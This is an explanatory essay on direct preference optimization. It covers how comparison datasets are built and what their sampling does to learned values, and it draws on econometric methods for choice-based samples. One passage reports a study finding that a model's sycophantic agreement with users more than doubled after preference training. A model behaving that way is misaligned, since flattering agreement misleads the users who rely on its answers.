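# Learning from non-representative comparison data in offline preference optimization

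## How preference datasets are made and what DPO learns from them

Developers turn a pretrained language model into a usable assistant through post-training. The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Preference optimization often comes next. A person or a program compares two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred one. The method is offline when it uses a fixed dataset of comparisons collected beforehand.

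Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the best-known offline method, direct preference optimization (DPO), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The standard approach at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. DPO replaces both steps with a single logistic regression. In *Lecture 6* of a 2026 course on post-training, Nathan Lambert calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model", and lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 among the recent models that use it or a variant. DPO is often a middle stage of training. *Thomson* (2026), for example, uses two rounds of DPO before reinforcement learning because they give the model a head start with much less compute.

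The people who build a preference dataset choose how to sample the comparisons in it. Whether that choice affects the model's final values depends on what DPO learns from each comparison.

### One record

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answers Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answers that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and suggests checking a current source. The annotator prefers GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the two responses and the preference label make one comparison pair.

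Three separate things had to happen to produce that record. Someone picked a prompt $x$, one or more models wrote responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and someone chose between them. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write the probability of a record as a product with one part for each. With $\rho$ for the distribution of prompts and $\mu$ for the sampling distribution, meaning the distribution that the responses come from, the probability of seeing this pair with $y_1$ as the winner is

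$$P(x, y_1, y_2, y_1 \succ y_2) = \rho(x)\,\mu(y_1 \mid x)\,\mu(y_2 \mid x)\,p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x).$$

(Kim and colleagues instead use $\mu$ for the prompts and $\pi$ for the responses.) The last factor, $p^*$, is the true probability that the annotator prefers $y_1$. It describes the people whose preferences the model is supposed to learn, while the other factors describe the choices of whoever built the dataset.

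The formula assumes that both responses are drawn independently from one source. The PRISM record breaks this assumption because its two answers came from different models, but this is easy to fix by replacing the middle of the formula with a joint distribution $\mu(y_1, y_2 \mid x)$. Label-dependent selection is a worse problem. If the builder chooses which pairs to keep based on which response won, or on something correlated with noise in the label, the last factor no longer equals $p^*$.

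### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to values, DPO needs a model of how people choose. It uses one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Each response has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number nobody observes, and the probability that one response beats another depends on the difference:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

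Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A reward gap of 1 raises the better response's chance to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88%, and a gap of 3 to 95%.

In the model, the probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding ten to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of reward, however many are collected. As Liu and colleagues point out, if the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, fitting the model amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. That regression has no intercept, so it must give each of two responses with identical features a 50% chance of being preferred.

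The model also places all responses to a prompt on a single scale, so it rules out a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. It can represent systematic disagreement between annotators only as noise.

### Deriving the DPO loss

A language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, is called a policy. Preference optimization looks for a policy $\pi$ that earns high reward without straying far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

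$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. According to Rafailov and colleagues, this penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the learned reward is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

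**Step 1: the optimal policy.** For a single prompt, the objective is the average over $\pi$ of $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. A little algebra turns this into $-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is smallest when its two arguments are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. It is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Unfortunately $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too expensive to calculate for a language model.

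**Step 2: the implicit reward.** Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy under training in the first term on the right gives the implicit reward. It is $\beta$ times the log of the factor by which training has multiplied a response's probability.

**Step 3: the logistic loss.** Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. The two responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels in the difference. This is the trick that makes DPO practical. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of policies, and maximum likelihood then gives the loss for a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, with $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser:

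$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat r(x,y) = \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward from step 2.

The sampling distribution is nowhere inside the logarithm. It enters only through the expectation, by deciding which pairs the average runs over.

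A small example shows what the optimum looks like. Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B three times in four, which under Bradley-Terry means a reward gap of $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, and suppose the reference policy produces B four times as often as A. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy triples the odds of A against B, and B still comes up slightly more often. With $\beta = 0.1$ it multiplies those odds by $3^{10}$, about 59,000, and B all but disappears. The preferences are the same in both cases. (Notation varies here too. Liu and colleagues write $\tau$ for $\beta$, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports the reciprocal, so that a larger value there means a weaker pull towards the reference policy.)

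Writing the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ loses no generality in principle. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function compatible with the Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to one of this form, where two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. But a network with finitely many parameters may be unable to represent the one that is needed.

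In training, each pair pushes up the log probability of its winner and pushes down that of its loser. The size of the push is proportional to $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, which is close to its maximum for pairs that the current model ranks badly wrong and close to zero for pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight could make the model degenerate. The loss depends only on the gap between $\hat r(x,y_w)$ and $\hat r(x,y_l)$, so, as Lambert notes, the winner's probability can fall during training as long as the loser's falls faster. The lost probability may move to responses that appear in no pair. This is one reason to care about coverage, which is how well the sampled responses include those a good policy would produce.

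### Three ways of building pairs

In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, people label pairs of responses sampled from the reference policy. They note that in practice one would like to reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from another model. In that case, they first fine-tune on the winning responses and use the resulting model as the reference policy. This moves the reference policy closer to the data without changing the data.

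In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) sort common preference datasets into three types by where the responses come from and who chooses the preferred one.

In the first type, both responses come from the same model, and a judge, usually a reward model or another language model, picks the winner. Huang and Goyal built a dataset of this type from the 60,000 prompts of UltraFeedback, a widely used public collection. They drew five responses per prompt from the model they were about to train, scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM, and kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. The scores therefore determined which two responses formed the pair as well as which one was labeled the winner.

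In the second type, the two responses come from different sources, and a judge again provides the label. The standard example is the binarized version of UltraFeedback, which has responses from a variety of models and labels based on GPT-4's ratings. Such a dataset isn't tied to the model being trained, so anyone can reuse it without generating or labelling anything new. The low cost explains much of this type's popularity.

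The third type also uses two sources but always labels the stronger model's response as the winner. *Olmo 3* (2025) introduces one such dataset, Dolci Think DPO, which was built for the Olmo open reasoning models and covers 200,000 prompts. Every winning response comes from Qwen3 32B and every losing one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, with no judge comparing them. The rationale, known as delta learning, is that the contrast between the responses matters more than the quality of either. Further supervised fine-tuning on the Qwen3 32B responses had made the Olmo model worse, but the same responses were useful when paired with worse ones. On the 32-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems from 66.2 to 70.7 and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 75.8 to 81.9, while the instruction-following score on IFEval fell from 83.9 to 80.6.

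For a dataset of this third type, the data-generating process no longer includes the factor $p^*$, and the label only records which model wrote which response. Huang and Goyal paired one response from Gemma-2-9B-IT with one from the weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and their reward model picked the Gemma response about 70% of the time. Always labeling Gemma the winner would therefore contradict the reward model's choice on about 30% of pairs. The Olmo team also filtered the winning responses by topic and for mentions of other developers' models but did not filter the losing responses, so the two responses in a pair differ in more than reasoning ability.

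Some evidence suggests that how a preference dataset is built affects the model's values as well as its benchmark scores. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that Olmo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubles after its DPO stage. That stage mixes 125,000 fixed-winner pairs with pairs in which GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 open models. Training on the judged pairs alone gave a lower rate than training on the fixed-winner pairs alone, but the two sets differ in both their source models and their labelling, so the comparison does not show which difference is responsible.

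### On-policy and off-policy pairs

A preference pair is on-policy if its responses came from the model being trained or a recent version of it, and off-policy if they came from other models, people or much older versions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, use a stricter definition that counts responses from any earlier version as off-policy. They also distinguish this from whether training is offline or online, which depends on whether the dataset is fixed or keeps growing during training. For example, a developer can sample pairs from a model, label them, freeze the dataset and then run DPO on it. This is offline training on pairs that are on-policy at first but gradually go out of date as the model changes.

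The type of dataset does not determine whether its pairs are on-policy either. Huang and Goyal also made same-source datasets from Gemma-2-9B-IT alone and used them to train Llama models, for which every pair was off-policy. Dolci Think DPO is off-policy for Olmo 3, and equally so for the model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), whose developers reused it. Their first attempt at DPO made the model less accurate. The borrowed pairs were probably not the cause, because the same recipe caused no such drop in a model with a conventional architecture, and DPO worked once the team switched off two mechanisms that balance load between their model's specialised sub-networks.

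### What can be unrepresentative

Each factor in the probability of a record can be unrepresentative independently of the others. Prompts are the easiest to check. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, classified the prompts in several open DPO datasets and found that requests for information made up 49% of UltraFeedback and 51% of HelpSteer. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning accounted for 2–6% each.

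Annotators can be unrepresentative too. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists unrepresentative labellers and almost entirely English data among the limitations of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback. Replacing human annotators with a model judge changes whose preferences the labels express, and judges disagree with one another. In four of the five datasets that Djuhera and colleagues examined, an independent reward model agreed with the recorded winner in only 70–80% of pairs, though this doesn't show whether the reward model or the original label was right in the remaining pairs.

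The responses are the main concern here, though Kim and colleagues worry more about noise in human preferences. They argue that this noise persists however much data one collects, whereas prompts and responses come from a well-understood, controllable process, so uncertainty about them shrinks as data accumulate. This seems right when the reference policy generates the responses, which they treat as the usual case. It is much less reassuring for a dataset like Dolci Think DPO, where more pairs from the two Qwen models would show more precisely how those models' responses compare, but would not reduce the distance between their responses and Olmo's. Outsiders often cannot measure that distance, because most developers of frontier models do not disclose their preference pairs. And the objective that DPO is meant to solve averages reward over the trained policy's own responses, while the loss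 it minimises averages over responses drawn from $\mu$.

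## Econometric theory of samples selected on people's choices

Transport economists faced a related problem in the 1970s. They wanted to know how commuters choose between driving and taking the bus. In many cities few commuters take the bus, so finding a handful of them in a random survey means interviewing a great many drivers. Interviewing people at the bus station is much cheaper, but bus riders then make up a far larger share of the sample than of the city's commuters, because people were selected by the same choice that the economists want to explain.

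Manski and Lerman (1977), in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*, showed how to estimate a choice model from a sample selected on people's choices. They pointed out that such samples can be collected outside transport too, since students, workers and patients also cluster according to their choices. Epidemiologists use the same design when they compare people who have a rare disease with people who don't, and call it a case-control study.

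### Random, exogenously stratified and choice-based samples

In an invented city of 10,000 commuters, 10% ride the bus and the rest drive. The riders are 800 of the 4,400 commuters who live near a bus stop and 200 of the 5,600 who live far from one. The choice of bus or car is the outcome, and distance from a stop is the explanatory variable.

In a random sample, everyone has the same chance of selection. In an exogenously stratified sample, the chance depends only on explanatory variables, so the economist might interview half of the people near a stop and a tenth of the people far from one. In an endogenously stratified sample, the chance depends on the outcome. A choice-based sample is the special case in which it depends only on which alternative the person chose, as when the economist interviews every bus rider and one driver in nine. (All of these designs select people. Researchers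 sometimes also sample the alternatives that each person could have chosen, which is a separate operation.)

Leaving out sampling noise, the designs produce these counts:

| | Near, bus | Near, car | Far, bus | Far, car | Odds of bus, near | Odds of bus, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city | 800 | 3,600 | 200 | 5,400 | 2 to 9 | 1 to 27 |
| Random, 1 in 5 | 160 | 720 | 40 | 1,080 | 2 to 9 | 1 to 27 |
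| Exogenously stratified | 400 | 1,800 | 20 | 540 | 2 to 9 | 1 to 27 |
| Choice-based | 800 | 400 | 200 | 600 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 3 |

The exogenously stratified sample has the wrong proportion of people living near a stop but the right odds within each group. In the choice-based sample, the odds in both groups are off by the same factor of nine.

Imbens and Lancaster, in *Efficient estimation and stratified sampling*, distinguish three ways to draw a stratified sample. A researcher can draw each person from a randomly chosen stratum, fix the number of people from each stratum in advance, or draw people at random from the population and then keep or discard them with probabilities that depend on the stratum. They show that the same estimation procedure works for all three. So a researcher who filters a random sample by outcome has an endogenously stratified sample, as does one who sampled by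 outcome from the start.

### Why exogenous sampling drops out of the likelihood

Let $i$ be the alternative that a person chose and $z$ the explanatory variables. The choice model gives $P(i \mid z, \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the unknown parameters, and $g(z)$ is the distribution of the explanatory variables in the population. Let $R(i,z)$ be the probability that the researcher samples a person with that choice and those characteristics. Bierlaire, in *Sampling*, a lecture on choice models, uses Bayes' theorem to write the probability of an observation, given that it is in the sample, as

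$$\Pr(i, z \mid \text{sampled}) = \frac{R(i,z)\,P(i \mid z,\theta)\,g(z)}{\sum_{z'} \sum_j R(j,z')\,P(j \mid z',\theta)\,g(z')}.$$

Under exogenous stratification $R$ depends only on $z$, so it comes out of the inner sum in the denominator. What remains inside is $\sum_j P(j \mid z',\theta)$, which equals one because everyone chooses something. The logarithm of the whole expression is then

$$\ln P(i \mid z,\theta) + \ln R(z) + \ln g(z) - \ln \sum_{z'} R(z')\,g(z').$$

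Only the first term contains $\theta$, so the other terms don't affect the maximum likelihood estimate. The researcher can therefore estimate the model as if the sample were random, without knowing either the sampling rates or the distribution of $z$.

This protects only the conditional probabilities. In the exogenously stratified sample above, 15% of people ride the bus, and a model that left out distance would estimate the city's bus share at 15%. Bierlaire warns that exogenous sampling can bias the results in this way if it depends on a variable that the model omits.

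An average over the sample can also be wrong when every conditional estimate is right. In *Stratifying on Treatment Status*, Hahn, Ham and colleagues (2024) study samples in which researchers over-represent people who received some treatment. One of their examples is an evaluation of a teaching approach used in only two schools in Dhaka, which combined all of those schools' students with a random sample from other schools. If, among students with the same characteristics, attending the two schools is unrelated to how well they would otherwise have done, then the comparison for each kind of student is sound. But averaging those comparisons over the sample gives too much weight to the kinds of student who attend the two schools, so the result isn't the average effect for the population. Researchers can still estimate the average effect on the treated students without correction, because the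 sample represents those students accurately.

### Why choice-based sampling does not drop out

When $R$ depends on the choice, it no longer comes out of the inner sum. The denominator becomes $\sum_j R(j)\,Q(j)$, where

$$Q(j) = \sum_{z} P(j \mid z,\theta)\,g(z)$$

is the share of the population that chooses $j$. This share depends on $\theta$, so the researcher can't ignore the denominator. It also depends on $g(z)$, the distribution of distances, incomes, fares and everything else in the model. Economists rarely know that distribution and usually prefer not to guess at it, which is why they model choices conditional on $z$ in the first place.

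In a choice-based sample, the explanatory variables themselves carry information about the parameters. In the invented city, 44% of commuters live near a stop, but 60% of the sample does, because it over-represents bus riders, who tend to live near stops. The size of this increase depends on how strongly distance affects the choice, which is one of the effects the researcher is trying to estimate. Distance is therefore no longer ancillary, because its distribution in the sample depends on $\theta$. Imbens and Lancaster note that this dependence comes from the sampling rather than from how commuters behave.

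One way round the unknown $g(z)$ is to ask a narrower question: given that a person is in the sample and has characteristics $z$, what is the probability that they chose $i$? In the answer, $g(z)$ cancels:

$$\Pr(i \mid z, \text{sampled}) = \frac{R(i)\,P(i \mid z,\theta)}{\sum_j R(j)\,P(j \mid z,\theta)}.$$

With only two alternatives, sampling on people's choices multiplies the odds of choosing one over the other by the ratio of their sampling rates. For bus riders and drivers, that ratio is nine.

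### The bus example in a logit model

The logit model makes the log odds of a choice a constant plus a weighted sum of explanatory variables. For the bus, the probability is $\sigma(a + bz)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, $a$ is the constant and $b$ is the slope. Let $z$ be 1 for people near a stop and 0 for everyone else. The odds in the whole city then give

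$$a = \ln \tfrac{1}{27} = -3.296, \qquad b = \ln\!\Big(\tfrac{2/9}{1/27}\Big) = \ln 6 = 1.792.$$

In the choice-based sample, half of which is bus riders, the same calculation gives

$$a = \ln \tfrac{1}{3} = -1.099, \qquad b = \ln\!\Big(\tfrac{2}{1/3}\Big) = \ln 6 = 1.792.$$

The slope is exactly right, so the model correctly estimates that a nearby stop multiplies the odds of riding by six. The constant is too high by $\ln 9 = 2.197$, the log of the ratio of the sampling rates. As a result, the uncorrected model predicts that 25% of people far from a stop take the bus, when fewer than 4% do.

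The result holds for any number of alternatives and explanatory variables. Under logit, sampling adds $\ln R(i)$ to the log score of each alternative, which is the same as changing its constant. Manski and Lerman credit the result to Daniel McFadden. Hosek (1979), in *An introduction to estimation with choice-based sample data*, presents it as the case in which researchers can use choice-based data without weights unless they want the intercepts.

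The condition that the model has a full set of constants is easy to overlook. Suppose the economist already knew the city's true constant and fixed it at −3.296, estimating only the slope from the choice-based sample. The fitted log odds for people near a stop would still have to match the sample's $\ln 2$, so the estimated slope would be $0.693 + 3.296 = 3.989$. The economist would conclude that a nearby stop multiplies the odds of riding by 54. The error is still $\ln 9$, but it is now in the slope, which is the parameter people care about. The Bradley-Terry regression has no constant, so it does not meet the condition.

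### Estimators for choice-based samples

The researcher must correct for choice-based sampling to get the constant right or to use a model other than logit. The four most common estimators in the literature differ mainly in how much they require of the researcher and how precise they are.

Manski and Lerman's estimator is the simplest. It is ordinary maximum likelihood, except that each person's contribution gets a weight equal to the population share of the chosen alternative divided by its share in the sample. With $H(i)$ for the sample share, it maximizes

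$$\sum_n \frac{Q(i_n)}{H(i_n)} \ln P(i_n \mid z_n, \theta).$$

In the example, bus riders get a weight of $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ and drivers get $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$. Applied to the choice-based row of the table, these weights turn 800, 400, 200 and 600 into 160, 720, 40 and 1,080, which are the counts in the random sample. In general, bus riders make up a share $H$ of the sample, so after weighting they have a total weight of $H \times Q/H = Q$ in the average log likelihood, as they would under random sampling. This argument doesn't depend on the form of $P$, so the weighting works for any choice model.

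The researcher must know the population shares, perhaps from a census or ticket sales. The method is still in everyday use. R-universe's *Choice-based sampling and WESML weights*, a guide to software for choice models, recommends it for surveys that interview travelers at the terminal of the mode they took. Its estimates are imprecise because each bus rider counts for a ninth as much as a driver, even though the researcher sampled this way to get more information from bus riders.

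Manski and McFadden (1981) proposed an alternative estimator that maximizes the conditional likelihood, which is the probability of each choice given $z$ and given that the person is in the sample. It uses $H(i)/Q(i)$ in place of the sampling rates, so it also requires the population shares. It adjusts the model's predictions to resemble the sample instead of adjusting the data to resemble the population, and every interview keeps its full weight. For logit with a full set of constants, this amounts to running an ordinary logit and subtracting the known shift from the constants. The estimator is still not as precise as possible, because conditioning on $z$ discards any information about $\theta$ in the distribution of $z$.

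Cosslett (1981), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Choice-Based Samples*, recovered that information by treating the unknown distribution $g(z)$ as a set of weights on the values of $z$ that appear in the sample, and choosing these weights together with $\theta$ to maximize the likelihood. The resulting estimator is efficient, meaning that no well-behaved estimator is more precise in large samples. It has versions with and without known population shares. The estimator is hard to compute because the weights and $\theta$ behave very differently, and standard optimization routines handle the combination badly.

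Imbens (1992), in *An Efficient Method of Moments Estimator for Discrete Choice Models*, matched Cosslett's precision with less computation. The derivation begins by pretending that $z$ can take only finitely many known values, in which case ordinary maximum likelihood applies. Imbens then rearranges the equations that define the solution until the list of possible values disappears from them, and shows that the equations remain valid when $z$ is continuous. They impose three kinds of condition:

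- The proportion of the sample from each stratum must match the design.
- The model's predicted probabilities, reweighted to undo the sampling, must average to the population shares.
- The derivative of the conditional log likelihood with respect to $\theta$ must average to zero.

The researcher can supply the population shares, leave them to be estimated, or supply only some of them.

Including the first condition improves precision even when the researcher designed the sample and already knows the proportions. Cosslett had similarly found that, in the conditional likelihood, using the sample's actual proportions gives a more precise estimate than using the true design probabilities.

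Some models cannot be fully estimated without the population shares. Imbens notes that in a binary logit with a constant, data sampled separately from the people who made each choice cannot determine both the constant and the population shares. For example, a sample of 1,000 bus riders and 1,000 drivers looks the same whether 10% or 40% of the city rides the bus, provided that the constant differs by the right amount. The researcher can still estimate the slope from the sample alone, but needs outside information to estimate the constant.

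Imbens compared the estimators on simulated data. The setting with the rarest choice closely resembles the bus example, with one alternative chosen by 90% of the population and samples that contain equal numbers of each. There were 200 samples of 200 observations, with the following averages and, in parentheses, standard deviations across samples:

| Sample and estimator | Constant (true value 2.51) | Slope (true value 1.00) |
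|---|---|---|
| Random sample, ordinary maximum likelihood | 2.56 (0.33) | 0.99 (0.33) |
| Equal shares, no correction | 0.32 (0.17) | 1.02 (0.21) |
| Equal shares, population-share weights | 2.52 (0.18) | 1.04 (0.25) |
| Equal shares, conditional likelihood | 2.51 (0.17) | 1.02 (0.21) |
| Equal shares, Imbens's moment estimator | 2.52 (0.09) | 1.02 (0.21) |

Without a correction the constant is off by 2.19, almost exactly $\ln 9$, and the slope is fine. (The constant moves down here because it belongs to the common alternative.)

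The reason to sample this way deliberately is that it makes the slope estimate more precise. In the table, the slope's standard deviation falls from 0.33 to 0.21, and a random sample would need about two and a half times as many observations to match that. Weighting loses part of this gain, which is equivalent to discarding roughly 30% of the equal-shares sample. Imbens's estimator doesn't improve the slope any further, but it halves the uncertainty about the constant. Much of that improvement comes from knowing the 90% figure, since the same estimator also cuts the constant's standard deviation on random samples, from 0.33 to 0.19.

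Weighted estimates can also look more precise than they are. In a companion simulation with a probit model, the weighted slope varied across samples with a standard deviation of 0.42, while its reported standard errors averaged only 0.30.

### Why the result is special to logit

Choice-based sampling multiplies the odds by a constant, whatever the model, and so adds a constant to the log odds. In a logit the log odds are $a + bz$, so the result is another logit with the same slope. Most other models don't have this property.

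Probit, which replaces the logistic function with the cumulative normal distribution, is the closest alternative. Consider three people whose probit scores, the $a + bz$ inside the function, are −2, −1 and 0. Their probabilities of riding the bus are 2.3%, 15.9% and 50%. If bus riders are oversampled by a factor of nine, these become 17.3%, 62.9% and 90%, which correspond to scores of −0.94, 0.33 and 1.28. The gaps between neighboring scores change from 1 and 1 to 1.27 and 0.95, so changing the constant alone cannot reproduce the new scores, and a probit that ignores the sampling can only approximate them by distorting its slope. In Imbens's simulation with a 90% alternative, the uncorrected probit slope averaged 2.06, compared with 1.82 for the conditional likelihood and the moment estimator. The bias is fairly small, about 13%, because the logistic and cumulative normal functions have similar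 shapes.

The damage can be much greater in models where some alternatives are closer substitutes than others. The standard example is the nested logit, which puts similar alternatives into groups, or nests. Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden (2006), in *The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples*, study a family of models that includes it. In this family, the probability of choosing $i$ is proportional to

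$$\exp\big(V_i + \ln G_i(V_1, \ldots, V_J)\big),$$

where $V_i$ is the value of alternative $i$, including its constant, and $G_i$ captures the competition from the other alternatives. Sampling adds $\ln R(i)$ to the exponent. In a plain logit the $G_i$ term is absent and the constant in $V_i$ can take up the extra amount. Here the same constant also appears inside every $G_i$, where sampling has added nothing. Adjusting it to fix the first term breaks the second, and the error spreads to the other parameters.

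For their simulation, they expanded 6,768 responses to a Swiss survey about regular trains, cars and Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed train, into a synthetic population of 507,600 travelers. They generated each traveler's choice from a nested logit with train and car in one nest, so the true parameters were known. Then they drew 100 samples of 5,000 travelers. Train users made up 13.4% of the population but 60% of each sample, while Swissmetro users made up 60.3% of the population and drivers 26.3%, but each group was only 20% of the sample.

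| Parameter | True value | Ordinary maximum likelihood | Corrected estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | −0.0083 | −0.0066 | −0.0083 |
| Train travel time | −0.0107 | −0.0094 | −0.0109 |
| Swissmetro travel time | −0.0081 | −0.0042 | −0.0080 |
| Car travel time | −0.0071 | −0.0065 | −0.0074 |
| Nest parameter | 2.27 | 2.74 | 2.26 |

Ordinary maximum likelihood underestimated the effect of Swissmetro travel time by nearly half. Planners often divide a time coefficient by the cost coefficient to estimate how much travelers would pay to save a minute, and for Swissmetro the uncorrected ratio was about 35% too low. The train time coefficient was off by only 12%, even though the samples over-represented train users, and the car coefficient was off by even less. In a second simulation, about home heating in Quebec, the cost coefficients were nearly right. Apart from the constants, the most biased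 parameter was the nest parameter, estimated at 2.16 instead of 3.

The corrected estimator in the last column adds an unknown sampling term for each alternative and estimates it along with the other parameters. The sampling term can sometimes be distinguished from the constant because the constant appears in two places in the formula and the sampling term in only one. However, the data contain little information for separating them. When Bierlaire and colleagues also estimated the sampling terms on the real Swiss survey, the standard error of the car constant rose from 0.08 to 2.15.

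The logit result does not generally extend to these richer models. Bierlaire's lecture lists two published claims that ordinary maximum likelihood recovers everything but the constants in them, and marks both as wrong. One is from an earlier paper by Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden. They did identify an exception where the result holds, in which the alternatives fall into separate blocks and the sampling rate is the same for every alternative within a block.

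### Selecting participants on an outcome

Weights can correct a choice-based sample because every kind of person has some chance of being sampled. If the researcher excludes some outcomes, the sampling rate for those outcomes is zero, and no weight can make up for the missing people. American economists faced this problem in the income-maintenance experiments of the late 1960s and 1970s, which guaranteed families a minimum income and measured how much less they worked.

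The New Jersey experiment admitted only families whose income in the year before it began was below one and a half times the poverty line. *The Evaluation of Results from Truncated Samples* (Hausman and Wise, 1976) explains how such a limit biases estimates of, for example, the effect of education on earnings. Poorly educated people mostly earn less than the limit and are admitted, but the well-educated people who are admitted are the minority who earn unusually little for their education. Education therefore appears to affect earnings less among the participants than in the population. On the pre-experiment data, Hausman and Wise found that ordinary least squares estimates were strongly biased toward zero.

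The limit applied only to that first year, but the selection continued to distort the data collected during the experiment itself, because people who earn little for their education in one year tend to do so in the next. Hausman and Wise estimated that about 86% of the variation in earnings that their explanatory variables left unexplained was permanent.

Hausman and Wise's correction, which models the earnings distribution as a normal curve with the top cut off, showed that the program reduced earnings by about 6%. A simple comparison of the two groups gave nearly the same answer. Log earnings rose by 0.190 among families in the control group and 0.134 among those who got the guarantee, a difference of 0.056, compared with the model's 0.058. Random assignment among the admitted families protected that comparison from selection bias, but it didn't protect estimates of how people respond to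 wages, which policymakers needed to predict the effects of untested plans. Other researchers who ignored the cutoff often found that higher wages reduced hours of work, whereas Hausman and Wise found that a 10% higher wage increased hours by about 1.4%.

Hausman and Wise (1983), in *Technical Problems in Social Experimentation*, criticize the income-maintenance experiments as a group more harshly. The designers had used income to decide both which families took part and which treatments they received, so even the simple comparison of treated and untreated families was unreliable. Estimating a separate effect within each income stratum would have solved the problem in theory, but there were too few families for the number of strata and treatments. The remaining option was a model that relied on assumptions about the shape of the income distribution. The experiments had been run to avoid such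 assumptions, and the results might not hold if the assumptions were wrong.

The designers selected on income because the policy was for low-income families and because it was hard to get money for experiments that guaranteed support to richer ones. Hausman and Wise prefer random selection, and they suspect that the extra families would have cost little compared with the fixed costs of running an experiment. If random selection is impossible, they recommend selecting families on the income predicted by their other characteristics instead of their actual income. The sample would still consist mostly of poor families, but the selection would depend only on explanatory variables, so the analyst could go back to simple methods.

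## When the choice of response pairs does not bias the learned values

A developer can take most of the responses in a dataset from strong models without selecting on the outcome, even though people tend to prefer those responses. The outcome of a comparison is which of the two responses won. The responses themselves are explanatory variables, like a commuter's distance from a stop. Interviewing commuters at the bus station is different because it selects people by the choice they made. Hausman and Wise relied on the same distinction when they recommended choosing families by their predicted income instead of their actual income.

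### Why the sampling probability cancels

Suppose the builder draws a prompt and two responses, decides whether to keep them, and only then asks an annotator to choose. Let $s(x,y_1,y_2)$ be the probability that the pair enters the dataset. The rule is blind to the label if $s$ is the same whichever response goes on to win. Writing $p^*$ for the true probability that $y_1$ wins, the probability that it wins among the pairs in the dataset is

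$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x,y_1,y_2,\text{sampled}) = \frac{s\,p^*}{s\,p^* + s\,(1-p^*)} = p^*.$$

The argument is the same as for exogenous stratification, with the prompt and the two texts in place of $z$. The Bradley-Terry regression has no constant to absorb a shift in the log odds, but no shift occurs here.

With unlimited data, the DPO loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{x,y_1,y_2} s(x,y_1,y_2)\,\big[\,p^* \ln p_\theta + (1-p^*)\ln(1-p_\theta)\,\big],$$

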